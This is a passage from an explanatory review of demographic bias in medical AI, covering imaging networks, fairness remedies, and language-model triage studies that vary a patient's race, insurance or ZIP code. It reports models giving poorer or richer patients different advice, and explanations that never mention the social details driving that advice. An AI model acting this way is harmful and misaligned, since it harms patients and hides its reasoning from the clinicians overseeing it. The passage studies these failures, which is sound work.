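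Small numbers also affect some of the results from Spain. The age gap exceeded 20 points for 45 of 48 findings. For one finding, a breathing tube in the neck, the gap was 100 points because the model missed every case in one age group and none in the other, but only 163 images in the collection showed such a tube.

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* examined another kind of newer model, a proprietary network that developers can adapt to their own tasks. Its features separated men from women, and racial groups, more clearly than those of an ordinary network trained on the Stanford X-rays. It also gave worse diagnoses. According to AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray model analysis reveals race and sex bias*, its performance was about 7% below the ordinary network's average for women on "no finding", and about 11% below it for Black patients on pleural effusion, a build-up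 of fluid around the lungs.

None of these later studies reported results by insurance type.

### Why a higher error rate does not prove a shortcut

A model can miss more disease in one group without using any information about the group. Suppose a model catches 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, whatever the patient's age. If 80% of ill older patients have severe disease, it will catch 88% of them. If only 40% of ill younger patients do, it will catch 74%. The model misses a larger share of the ill younger patients (26% against 12%) only because more of them have mild disease.

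Which groups appear to fare worse also depends on the error measure. *Underdiagnosis bias* reports another measure, the share of patients who were ill among those the model had found healthy. This share was lower for women and younger people than for men and older people, because fewer women and younger people were ill to begin with. The model was still more likely to miss disease in the women and younger people who had it.

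Researchers disagree about where such gaps come from. A systematic review, *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, sorted the sources of bias described in the studies it covered. Unrepresentative data accounted for 38% of the instances, algorithm design for 21%, and labels for 19%. These figures show how often researchers described each source, but don't measure how much each contributes to the errors.

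### Matching patients by age and disease

Black patients in the Boston and Stanford collections are a few years younger on average than White patients, and fewer of them have pleural effusion. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested whether such differences could explain the racial gap. They trained networks like those in the underdiagnosis study, then resampled the test images to include equal numbers of White, Asian and Black patients, with similar ages and rates of disease across the groups.

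| Percentage of ill patients the model missed | White, original | Black, original | White, redrawn | Black, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False "no finding", Boston | 19 | 25 | 20 | 21 |
| False "no finding", Stanford | 20 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| Missed pleural effusion, Boston | 16 | 21 | 15 | 20 |
| Missed pleural effusion, Stanford | 23 | 29 | 22 | 28 |

The gap in false "no finding" results almost disappeared, which suggests that it came mainly from the mix of patients. The gap for pleural effusion hardly changed, so something else must explain it.

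For pleural effusion, the networks ranked Black patients at least as accurately as White patients, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.89 in Boston, and produced fewer false positives for Black patients. But they also gave Black patients lower scores overall, so a single threshold for everyone missed more cases among them. Glocker and colleagues therefore describe the networks as performing differently rather than worse for Black patients, but note that the difference would still matter in a clinic.

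They also tested each network on the other hospital's images and found much the same gaps, which they take as a sign that the gaps come from the test patients and not from anything the networks learned. This is weaker evidence than the results from the redrawn test sets, because both networks could have learned the same bias from their own hospital's data. Racial differences in laboratory testing, for instance, were almost identical in Boston and Ann Arbor.

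Matching patients by age helps to find the cause of a gap, but a gap caused by age differences is still harmful. If a model misses more disease in young people, and a hospital's Black patients are younger, the model will miss more disease in those patients. The model may also be using age as a shortcut, which an age-matched comparison would not reveal.

### Networks that encode more tend to have larger gaps

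If networks use demographic information as a shortcut, those that encode more of it should have larger performance gaps between groups. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in chest X-rays, skin images and eye images. Their six X-ray collections came from Boston, Stanford, Maryland (two), Spain and Vietnam.

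The researchers trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, varying the training method and its settings. Each network predicted one of four labels: no finding, pleural effusion, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. The researchers measured how well a new final layer could predict age, race, sex, or race and sex together from each network's features. They then compared how often the network missed disease in two groups, such as people aged 18 to 40 and people over 80. The gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points.

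Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger gaps. The correlation between encoding strength and gap size (1 is perfect) was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and an enlarged heart, 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and a collapsed lung.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts. The correlations make this plausible but do not establish it, because the networks also differed in other ways. A setting that makes a network encode age more strongly might also make it worse at detecting mild disease, which would widen the gap between age groups even if the network never used age.

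### Removing race hardly changed the diagnoses

A more direct test is to remove an attribute from a network's features and see whether its diagnoses get worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using six existing networks and 230,697 X-rays from the Boston hospital. To remove race, they adjusted the features so that each had the same average for Black and White patients. They then trained a new final layer to detect ten findings, and repeated the process for 23 other attributes, including sex and illnesses.

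| Attribute removed | AUC for predicting it from the features | Average fall in AUC for the ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The features predicted sex and race better than heart failure, but removing information about heart failure harmed the diagnoses far more. The effect of removing an attribute depended mainly on how closely it was associated with the findings in this hospital's patients. All six networks predicted race with an AUC of at least 0.71, although four had been trained only on everyday photographs, so a network can encode race without having learned anything about disease.

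Removing race did not close the gap between racial groups either. The average difference in AUC between the best and worst of four groups was 0.071 before and 0.070 after. Part of this gap is probably noise. The four groups had almost the same AUC when averaged over all the findings, between 0.75 and 0.77, so no group did consistently much worse than the others.

This is good evidence against a simple racial shortcut in these networks, but it doesn't rule out a more complex one. Equalising the averages removes only the simplest traces of race, and a more flexible model could still recover race from the adjusted features with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also trained only the final layer of the networks, whereas Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained whole networks, as developers often do. Training the whole network gives it more opportunity to learn a shortcut.

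### Brain scans with a deliberately unbalanced training set

The Michigan experiments with skewed X-ray data showed that networks can learn a demographic shortcut. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, looked for the same effect in brain MRI scans. They trained two types of network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. In some training sets, most of the Alzheimer's patients were one sex and most of the healthy people were the other. The test set had the opposite imbalance, so a network that had learned to use sex would make more mistakes.

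Performance dropped significantly compared with networks trained and tested on the same mix. The same experiment with race produced a smaller drop. The researchers had too few Black participants to create as strong an imbalance. With so few Black Alzheimer's patients to learn from, a network might also simply have failed to learn what the disease looks like in them.

Achara and colleagues ranked brain regions by their importance to each prediction. If a network had learned a racial shortcut, the regions that became more important after unbalanced training should be those another network used to identify race. The rankings agreed fairly well for sex, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85. For race, the correlation was 0.32 with one type of network and 0.08 with the other, so this evidence for a racial shortcut is weak.

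Like the Michigan experiments, the study does not show how often such shortcuts arise in practice, because its reversed test sets were a worst case.

### Correcting a model at one hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training with several methods for reducing gaps:

- *Rebalancing* changes how often the network sees each group, so that small groups count for more.
- *Worst-group training* gives extra weight to the group for which the network is doing worst.
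- *Adversarial training* tries to make the network forget the attribute. A second network tries to guess the attribute from the first one's features, and training continues until it does badly.

The last two methods worked well on new patients from the same hospital. Networks trained in the ordinary way missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in the other. The best of the corrected networks closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC. Rebalancing reduced the gaps in some cases.

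AUC reflected only some of the drawbacks of fairer networks. For "no finding", these networks also scored worse on two other measures of accuracy, and their calibration differed more between groups.

Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose a test catches 80% of ill people and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people, whatever their age. If 40 of every 100 older patients are ill, the test will flag 44 of the 100, and 73% of those flagged will be ill. If 10 of every 100 younger patients are ill, it will flag 26, and only 31% of those will be ill. A positive result is therefore much less likely to be correct for a younger patient, even though the test's error rates are the same for both groups.

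### Fairness at one hospital often did not carry over

The researchers then tested the Boston networks on the other five X-ray collections. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but this was not reliably true of fairness. In five of 16 combinations of finding and attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three others, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly linked to smaller gaps elsewhere.

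In one example, a network trained at Stanford gave false "no finding" results to men and women equally often. On the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, so the women's rate was about 3 points higher.

A hospital usually has to choose a model before it has results for its own patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues therefore compared eight ways of choosing one using only the original hospital's data. They excluded any network whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary network. Among the rest, choosing the network that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Of the training methods they compared, adversarial training gave the smallest gaps at other hospitals.

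Adversarial training worked slightly better than worst-group training, according to Trafton's MIT News article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. Of the six collections, only the Boston and Stanford data recorded race, so the evidence on race comes from fewer hospitals.

Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead researchers, told MIT News that hospitals should test any outside model on their own patients and train their own models when they have enough data. When the study came out in 2024, the Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test a model at another hospital.

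### The case against making a model blind to group

Forcing a model to ignore patients' group can make it worse for everyone, because signs of disease may also be signs of age or sex. Suppose 60 of every 100 older patients and 10 of every 100 younger patients have an enlarged heart. A network that measures heart size accurately therefore also picks up information about age. If its features must reveal nothing about age, it has to flag the same proportion of each group, say 35 of every 100. For every 100 patients in each group, it will then miss at least 25 older patients with enlarged hearts and raise at least 25 false alarms among younger ones.

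Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested two adversarial methods, one of which reduces this problem by hiding the attribute only among patients with the same diagnosis. A network can then flag older patients more often if more of them are ill.

Requiring equal error rates can also do harm. If a disease is harder to detect in one group, the easiest way to equalise the rates may be to make more mistakes in the other group. Critics call this "levelling down". Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that when an attribute affects a disease, a model should rely on it as much as its true effect warrants.

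In their own experiments, adversarial training did not reduce overall accuracy much, so removing information about an attribute does not always make a network much less accurate. But they had excluded the least accurate networks before comparing fairness across hospitals, and none of the networks had lost all information about the attribute.

A hospital could instead set a different threshold for each group, which would address the low pleural effusion scores of Black patients without retraining the network. The hospital would have to know each patient's race and use it openly. *Underdiagnosis bias* raises further objections. Race categories have unclear boundaries, and small overlapping groups have too few patients to set a reliable threshold. A threshold that makes missed disease equally common across groups can also make false alarms much more common in one of them.

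### Distorting the images

In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) randomly rotated, slanted, shrank and warped chest X-rays before training, hoping to disrupt the patterns that reveal a patient's race, age or sex while leaving the disease visible. This remedy does not require anyone to know those attributes.

The distortion made race much harder to recognise, reducing the AUC from 0.95 to 0.78. The average AUC for detecting disease and other findings fell from 0.744 to 0.724, but error rates differed somewhat less between groups.

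| Difference in error rate between groups | Original X-rays | Distorted X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 5.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Age | 20.8 points | 17.9 points |
| Sex | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |

These improvements are small compared with their uncertainty. The original racial gap alone could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. Some other gaps grew, including the AUC difference between age groups, which rose from 0.114 to 0.125.

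It is also unclear whether the improvements came from hiding the attributes. The gap between the sexes shrank the most in relative terms, but networks could still identify sex from the distorted X-rays almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.986 compared with 0.992 before distortion.

On brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, distortion reduced the gap in error rates between age groups from 27 to 13 points and the gap between the sexes from 26 to 18. The test set had only 243 images, often with several from the same person. Wang, Kuo and colleagues also compared distortion with rebalancing, adversarial training and other methods, and no method was best for every group and measure.

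### Collecting more data from the group that does worse

Adding patients from a neglected group may not fix the problem, because a group's share of the data does not reliably predict how well a model performs for that group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues compared each group's share of the patients with a condition with the model's true-positive rate for that group, and found a significant relationship in only six of 33 comparisons.

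*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for deciding whose data to collect. Researchers use about 1,000 images to estimate how hard each group's scans are for a network to learn. They then add images either equally from both groups or mainly from the group whose scans are harder to learn. The table shows the AUC for three findings before and after they added the images.

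| Finding | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.79 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.70 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.61 |

The method improved detection of fluid in the lungs for both groups. For consolidation, the study reports a 29% reduction in bias, but predictions became worse for both groups (levelling down).

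The benefit was also smaller with a larger and more accurate type of network. For a collapsed lung, the difference in AUC between White and Black patients fell only from 0.074 to 0.070. For pneumonia, the AUC for Black patients rose from 0.771 to 0.784, and the AUC for White patients did not fall.

AEquity is one of the few corrections that researchers have tested by insurance type. It reduced the gap in missed disease between Black patients on Medicaid and White patients by a third.

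## Do language models change their advice with a patient's race, insurance or postcode?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a description of a patient and recommend what to do next. Developers train them on vast amounts of text instead of one hospital's records, so the training data has no insurance column to delete or single label to check. But anyone can change a detail in the description and see whether the advice changes.

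### What a counterfactual vignette can show

In a *counterfactual vignette* test, researchers repeatedly give a language model the same short description of a patient (a vignette), changing only one social detail, such as race or insurance. Language models generate text partly at random, so researchers need many answers to each version before they can compare the versions.

Suppose a model recommends the emergency room for a patient with stomach pain in 60 of 100 answers when the description lists private insurance, and in 75 of 100 when it lists no insurance. Because nothing else differs, the test shows that the model uses insurance status in its advice and doesn't just encode it. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal features.

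The test can't show which answer is right. The model may send too few insured patients to the emergency room, too many uninsured ones, or both. A social detail can also be medically relevant, since an uninsured person is more likely to have undiagnosed diabetes.

How researchers present the detail also matters. Someone who writes "I'm uninsured" in a message about a headache may seem to be asking for advice that takes cost into account. Real records, like the nursing notes from Boston and New York, reveal social position in many places at once, so a test that changes one word may understate the effect. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) varied 32 indirect clues to social position, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, and reports that models discriminated based on them.

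Most vignette tests also force the model to pick from a short list of answers. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) criticise an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That test allowed only four answers and stopped the chatbot from asking questions, which is not how people use it. Preventing questions could also distort measured differences in advice between social groups, because a chatbot that can ask whether a patient has a doctor has less need to guess.

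### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation.

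The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income patients. A summary from the University of California, San Francisco, *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, adds that the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when these were not clinically necessary. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* puts the excess in mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients at six- to sevenfold.

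The models offered poor patients fewer scans and some marginalised groups more interventions, and either can be a mistake. UCSF reports that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend. That mismatch is better evidence of error than inconsistency alone, although doctors' recommendations can also be biased. Changing the instructions given to one model, GPT-4o, reduced the bias in 67% of cases.

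*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that the main sources of bias were income, insurance, sex and ethnicity. One of the models, Qwen, suggested transfer more often for uninsured patients.

### One headache and twelve ZIP codes

In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) tested whether a model's advice would change with the patient's neighbourhood when the patient's message included nothing else about social position. The patient reported two weeks of headache that painkillers didn't relieve, with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These can be signs of raised pressure inside the skull, which needs urgent evaluation. The model had to choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care.

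In the first experiment, the message also stated the patient's circumstances, such as private insurance through a job in finance, no insurance, or a home in public housing. Wong collected 30 answers to each version from each of three models. In the second experiment, the message gave only a ZIP code. Wong compared six pairs of rich and poor ZIP codes, such as New York's Upper East Side (median household income $158,677) and South Bronx ($24,086).

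| Model | Lowest emergency referral rate, circumstances stated | Highest rate, circumstances stated | Poor ZIP codes minus rich ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% (one of the "nicer postcodes") | 73% (uninsured, or public housing) | 11.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% (private insurance) | 100% (uninsured) | −0.1 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% (two jobs, no insurance) | 100% (uninsured) | 2.0 points |

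When patients' circumstances were stated, the rates differed by 13 to 50 points within each model. For Gemini and Claude, the rates were higher for poorer patients. GPT's 13-point difference was between two descriptions of uninsured people, so it is weak evidence of a difference between rich and poor, and Wong calls it only suggestive. Gemini changed where it sent patients even though it rated the symptoms as almost equally severe in every version, between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10.

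Given only a ZIP code, Gemini recommended the emergency room for 75.1% of patients from poor areas and 63.7% of those from rich areas. This 11.4-point gap was in the same direction in all six pairs. When Wong made the model's answers less random, the gap was similar (11.9 points), but one pair reversed. Wong did not control for race, and the poor and rich ZIP codes may also differ in racial make-up, so Gemini could have been responding to race as well as income.

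Wong found no reliable effect of ZIP code in the other two models, partly because of the case chosen. A difference as small as Claude's could give the reported p-value of 0.31 only if almost all of its 960 answers were the same. The same calculation for GPT gives a referral rate of about 98%. Both models must have sent nearly everyone to the emergency room, so a poor ZIP code had almost no room to raise the rate. A rich ZIP code could still have lowered the rate, as private insurance did for Claude, but it did not. A milder case would better test whether these models respond to ZIP codes.

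None of Gemini's 2,100 explanations in the ZIP code experiment mentioned income, cost, access or location. They listed the same warning signs whatever the model decided, so a hospital that checked the model by reading its explanations would find nothing wrong.

Wong also instructed the models to ignore occupation, insurance and address. This roughly halved Gemini's ZIP code gap, to 5.8 points, but widened it for the pair in the San Francisco Bay Area. It also eliminated Claude's gap between insured and uninsured patients. However, the instruction also told the models to judge urgency by the worst plausible cause of the symptoms, which could raise referrals for everyone. Part of the improvement may have come from that rather than from ignoring social position.

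The study has one author and one usable case. In a second case, with abdominal symptoms, the models recommended the emergency room every time, so it showed no differences between patients. The study also used cheaper models, and their makers have since released newer ones, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

### When the emergency room is the right advice

Sending poorer patients to the emergency room more often may be sensible. American emergency departments must treat people whether or not they can pay, but someone without insurance or a regular doctor may be unable to get an appointment soon. Suppose 10 in every 100 people with certain symptoms have something dangerous that a prompt appointment would catch. One dangerous case will be missed if 90% of them can get an appointment, and seven if only 30% can. The same symptoms can therefore justify different advice, and doctors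 often consider such circumstances when they send patients home.

Wong accepts that the emergency room may be the right choice for a patient without a doctor, and claims only that the models are inconsistent. The study nevertheless gives four reasons why the behaviour is hard to defend:

- A ZIP code describes an area, not the patient's own access to care.
- The model does not disclose its assumption, so the patient cannot correct it.
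- The patient asked whether the symptoms were dangerous, not what they could afford.
- These symptoms need urgent evaluation in anyone, yet Gemini sent only 58% to 72% of patients from rich ZIP codes to the emergency room.

Wong considers the last reason decisive because it means the model was failing richer patients. This is a strong point, but the study recorded only whether the model chose the emergency room, so a same-day appointment counted the same as one next month. An appointment might be good advice for someone who can see a doctor that afternoon. The third reason seems weak, since someone asking what to do about a headache presumably wants advice they can follow.

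The first two reasons are more persuasive together. Suppose 60% of people in a poor district have no regular doctor, compared with 20% in a rich one. A model that goes by district will wrongly assume that the other 40% of the poor district have no doctor, and that the 20% in the rich district do. Patients in the first group may face a large, unnecessary bill, and patients in the second may wait for an appointment they can't get. The model could avoid both errors and still take access to care into account by asking patients whether they have a doctor, or by advising everyone to go to the emergency room if they can't see a doctor within a day.

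The defence is stronger when a patient has said they are uninsured, although some uninsured people do have a doctor. It does not explain the scans in the study by Omar and colleagues, because those patients were already in an emergency department. If poor patients are less likely to get a follow-up appointment, that is a reason to do more tests before they leave.

### Race and teams of models

Some medical systems have several copies of a model discuss a case before giving a joint answer, in the hope that the group will correct individual mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether such groups also remove racial bias. They used 120 cases from a Boston emergency department and changed only the patient's recorded race. The models rated urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

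Before any discussion, changing the patient's race from White to Black altered the rating by at least one level in 6% to 11% of comparisons, depending on the model. Most of these changes made the Black version more urgent, by 99 to 11 for Llama and by 63 to 26 for Phi-4, the most balanced of the five models. Some changes would have happened by chance because the models' answers vary anyway, but chance changes should be split evenly between more and less urgent.

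The researchers then built teams of five copies of each model. The copies answered separately, read one another's answers over two rounds, and passed their ratings to a final step that produced the team's decision. The teams used four designs: every copy read all the others, each read its two neighbours in a ring, each read only the one before it in a chain, or one central copy read the rest.

All 20 combinations of model and design rated the Black versions as more urgent on average, but these results are not independent because they come from the same 120 cases and only five models. Discussion can cancel errors that differ between copies, but not errors that all the copies share.

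The effect was also small. The largest average gap was 0.07 of a level, equivalent to moving seven in every 100 Black patients up one level. On the 60 cases with a reference rating, the models' individual ratings were wrong by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, so race affected the ratings far less than the models' ordinary error did.

Wang and colleagues argue that extra urgency for Black patients is still a harm. Emergency departments have limited staff and beds, so moving one patient up the queue delays others, and unneeded tests and admissions carry risks. The shift could be justified as a correction for staff who underestimate Black patients' needs only if it matched the size of that error, which the study did not measure. The models also tended to rate urgency below the reference ratings, so in four of the five models, the shift made ratings of the Black versions slightly more accurate.

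Several attempts to remove the gap failed. Adding a fairness instruction to the final step, or deleting every mention of race from its input, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 of a level, because the individual ratings already differed before that step. Asking each copy to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. As with Gemini's ZIP codes, the written explanations did not reveal the cause. In a rerun with two of the models, the team's rating differed by race in 62 of 720 comparisons, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those ratings mentioned race.

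Removing race before any copy saw the case necessarily eliminated the gap and hardly affected accuracy. That is the obvious remedy for these vignettes, but real notes contain other clues to race, so the researchers also gave the five copies different versions of the patient, including one Black and one White, and let them discuss the case. When every copy could read all the others, the final difference between the copy that saw a Black patient and the copy that saw a White one was 67% to 94% smaller than the racial gap in an ordinary team. In the chain design, this difference was larger than the ordinary gap for three of the five models.

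### Diabetes risk from race alone

In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to judge a person's risk of type 2 diabetes from race, ethnicity or gender alone. The model sometimes gave Black, Hispanic and Asian people a higher risk than White people, which matches the pattern in American figures for diagnosed diabetes.

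Its answers gave contradictory reasons. Some stated that diabetes was more common in White people than in other groups, while others stated that it was more common in Black and Hispanic people. They also disagreed on whether men or women were at higher risk. A model that had learned a reliable fact about diabetes would not produce these contradictions. Even the answers that matched the official figures may contain label bias, since those figures count diagnoses.

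When a prompt contains no medical information, a model has little besides race on which to base its prediction, so this experiment does not show how much race matters when the model also has a patient's notes. Another comparison, which added demographic details to the notes, comes closer to showing this. The added details improved the language models' predictions overall, but they affected groups differently at the two hospitals that supplied the data. At one, they widened the racial and gender imbalances in who the models flagged as at risk. At the other, they narrowed the gender imbalance and raised predictions most for Asian patients. From the notes alone, Llama 3.1 8B predicted diabetes poorly, with an AUC of 0.58 at the first hospital and 0.54 at the second.

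### Details that push a sick patient down the queue

A 2026 emergency triage study in *npj Digital Medicine* checked language models' answers against what happened to patients. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers paired patients from Stanford and Boston who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, and asked three open models which was more likely to deteriorate. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. Given neutral clinical information, the models chose that patient at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added details to the records to see whether the models would switch to the wrong patient.

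Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports on a study that made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Race, language and insurance status did not cause consistent harmful switches. A history of frequent emergency visits caused them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a psychiatric history in up to 9.5%.

The result for race is compatible with the one from the teams of models. If a model rates Black patients as slightly more urgent, adding "Black" to the record of the patient who will deteriorate makes the right choice more likely, so it would not count as harmful. Insurance could also still affect priority indirectly, because people who can't get a regular doctor may use the emergency room more and would then be ranked lower for being labelled frequent visitors.

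Knowing the outcome does not fully settle whether a model should use a detail. Suppose 5% of frequent visitors deteriorate, compared with 10% of other patients who look equally ill. A model that gave frequent visitors lower priority would usually be right, but the study would count a harmful switch for every frequent visitor who deteriorated. To tell a useful predictor from a prejudice, researchers would need to know how often real patients with each detail deteriorate.

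The experiments on wording are less open to this objection. Stigmatising phrases caused more harmful switches than neutral ones every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The paired phrases do not always describe the same facts, and one pair contrasts opioid addiction under treatment with heroin injected that day. But a recent injection would, if anything, make a patient's condition more dangerous, so it is hard to see a medical reason to lower their priority.

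Language models can also put a stigmatising detail into a record by mistake. Hospitals can use them to turn free-text notes into data, such as whether a patient takes drugs. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether mentions of drinking or smoking would mislead a model into recording drug use. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B recorded drug use from notes that contained no evidence of it.

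| Instructions to the model | Patients who drink or used to | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 66% | 29% |
| Three worked examples | 48% | 12% |
| Warning not to make assumptions | 41% | 5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34% | 7% |

Better instructions prevented many errors, especially for patients who did not drink. Drinkers were about twice as likely as non-drinkers to be falsely recorded as using drugs when the prompt only described the task, and five times as likely when step-by-step reasoning was added.

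Deleting the mentions of alcohol lowered the error rate only from 66% to 55%, so other parts of the note must also have led the model to report drug use. The patient's sex may have contributed, since the error rate among drinkers was 71% for men and 54% for women. Another model, Qwen, made the error slightly more often for women in the same kind of notes, so the direction of the sex difference depends on the model. Sakib and colleagues did not compare patients by race or insurance. But if clinicians ask some groups about alcohol more often than others, those groups will probably have more false records of drug use.

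## Which tests can tell a shortcut from a real medical signal?

Researchers can test whether a language model uses a patient's race by changing one word in the description and comparing the answers. They can't do this with a chest X-ray, because nobody knows which features reveal race, so they have to use less direct tests. Some need only the training data, while one involves training more than a hundred versions of a model. Almost all of these tests assume the recorded diagnosis is correct.

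### Predicting the label without the scan

In the easiest test, researchers try to predict the label from attributes such as age, sex or insurance type, without the medical data. An AUC well above 0.5 means the dataset contains a possible shortcut. Sharma did this with age and sex for ODIR-5K, a public collection of 6,713 retinal photographs. The two attributes predicted cataract with an AUC of 0.73, glaucoma with 0.63 and high blood pressure with 0.53.

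A model can reach a high AUC without relying on a shortcut. Networks detected cataract from photographs with an AUC of about 0.97. Sharma then paired each eye with a cataract with an unaffected eye from a patient of similar age. Age and sex now predicted cataract no better than guessing, but the networks still reached an AUC of 0.96, so they were evidently recognising the cataract itself.

A weak association does not rule out a shortcut. Brown and colleagues found that a network used age as a shortcut for pleural effusion, although patients with the condition were only three years older on average than those without it. They found no clear shortcut for acne, where the age difference was almost 19 years.

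Even so, the association between an attribute and a diagnosis can help predict how much accuracy a model loses when the attribute is removed from its features. Kim and colleagues removed race and 23 other attributes from the features of chest X-ray networks. They also calculated an odds ratio for each attribute and finding, which is the odds of the finding in patients with the attribute divided by the odds in patients without it. The strength of this association explained 51% of the variation in how much accuracy the networks lost. Adding how strongly the networks encoded the attribute explained less than one percentage point more.

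Kim and colleagues' main data all came from one Boston hospital, and the size of the effect varied between findings. They therefore suggest that a hospital calculate the odds ratios for its own patients and use them to decide which attributes to examine first.

### Scoring a dataset with G-AUDIT

A model can exploit an attribute only if it can recover the attribute from its input. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that measures how well an attribute predicts the label and how easily a model can detect it. An auditor can apply it to images, text or tables before anyone trains a diagnostic model.

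The first measure, *utility*, is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose half of all patients are ill, so that H(*Y*) is 1 bit, and half have public insurance. If 60% of the publicly insured and 40% of the privately insured are ill, knowing a patient's insurance reduces the uncertainty to 0.97 bits, and the utility is 0.03. If the figures are 80% and 20%, the utility is 0.28. G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance and for the number of categories.

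The auditor measures *detectability* by training a separate model to guess the attribute from the scan or record, then calculating the mutual information between the guesses and the true values. A model might guess a patient's age by recognising a disease of old age, so when the disease affects the input, the auditor trains one model for ill patients and another for healthy ones.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or benign.

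| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height in pixels | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size carried the greatest risk, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. An auditor who checked only patient characteristics would have missed them. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect, but it did not help predict malignancy in this dataset, so a network would gain little by using it as a shortcut. A network trained on these images could still work less well on dark skin.

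The researchers also tested 5,201 passages from medical records, which people had labelled for stigmatising language. In two of three tasks, the clinical specialty was more useful for predicting the label than the patient's race or sex. But specialty can be a proxy for both, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

The third dataset covered 34,386 intensive care patients, and its inputs for predicting death included race and insurance. The easiest attributes to detect included a missing temperature reading and the use of a ventilator. A missing reading may only reflect how one ward keeps records, while a patient on a ventilator is more likely to die. G-AUDIT can't distinguish between these cases, and Drenkow and colleagues accept that someone with medical knowledge has to decide which high-scoring attributes are legitimate.

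To estimate how much a shortcut could harm a model's performance, researchers added an artificial mark to the data, trained models with it, and then reversed its meaning in the test data. When the mark was as useful for prediction as some of the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and always misleading in the test. A patient's age would be much harder for a skin-lesion network to detect.

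### Why encoding does not prove use

Researchers can test whether a trained model encodes a patient attribute by training a new final layer to predict it, as Yang and colleagues did for age, race and sex.

Glocker and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why a probe can recover information that a network does not use. In their example, a network calculates two features of each shape. The sum of the features separates blue from orange, and their difference separates circles from crosses. A network trained to recognise colour needs both features, but only to calculate their sum. A probe could still recover the shape perfectly from their difference, even though shape plays no part in the network's decisions.

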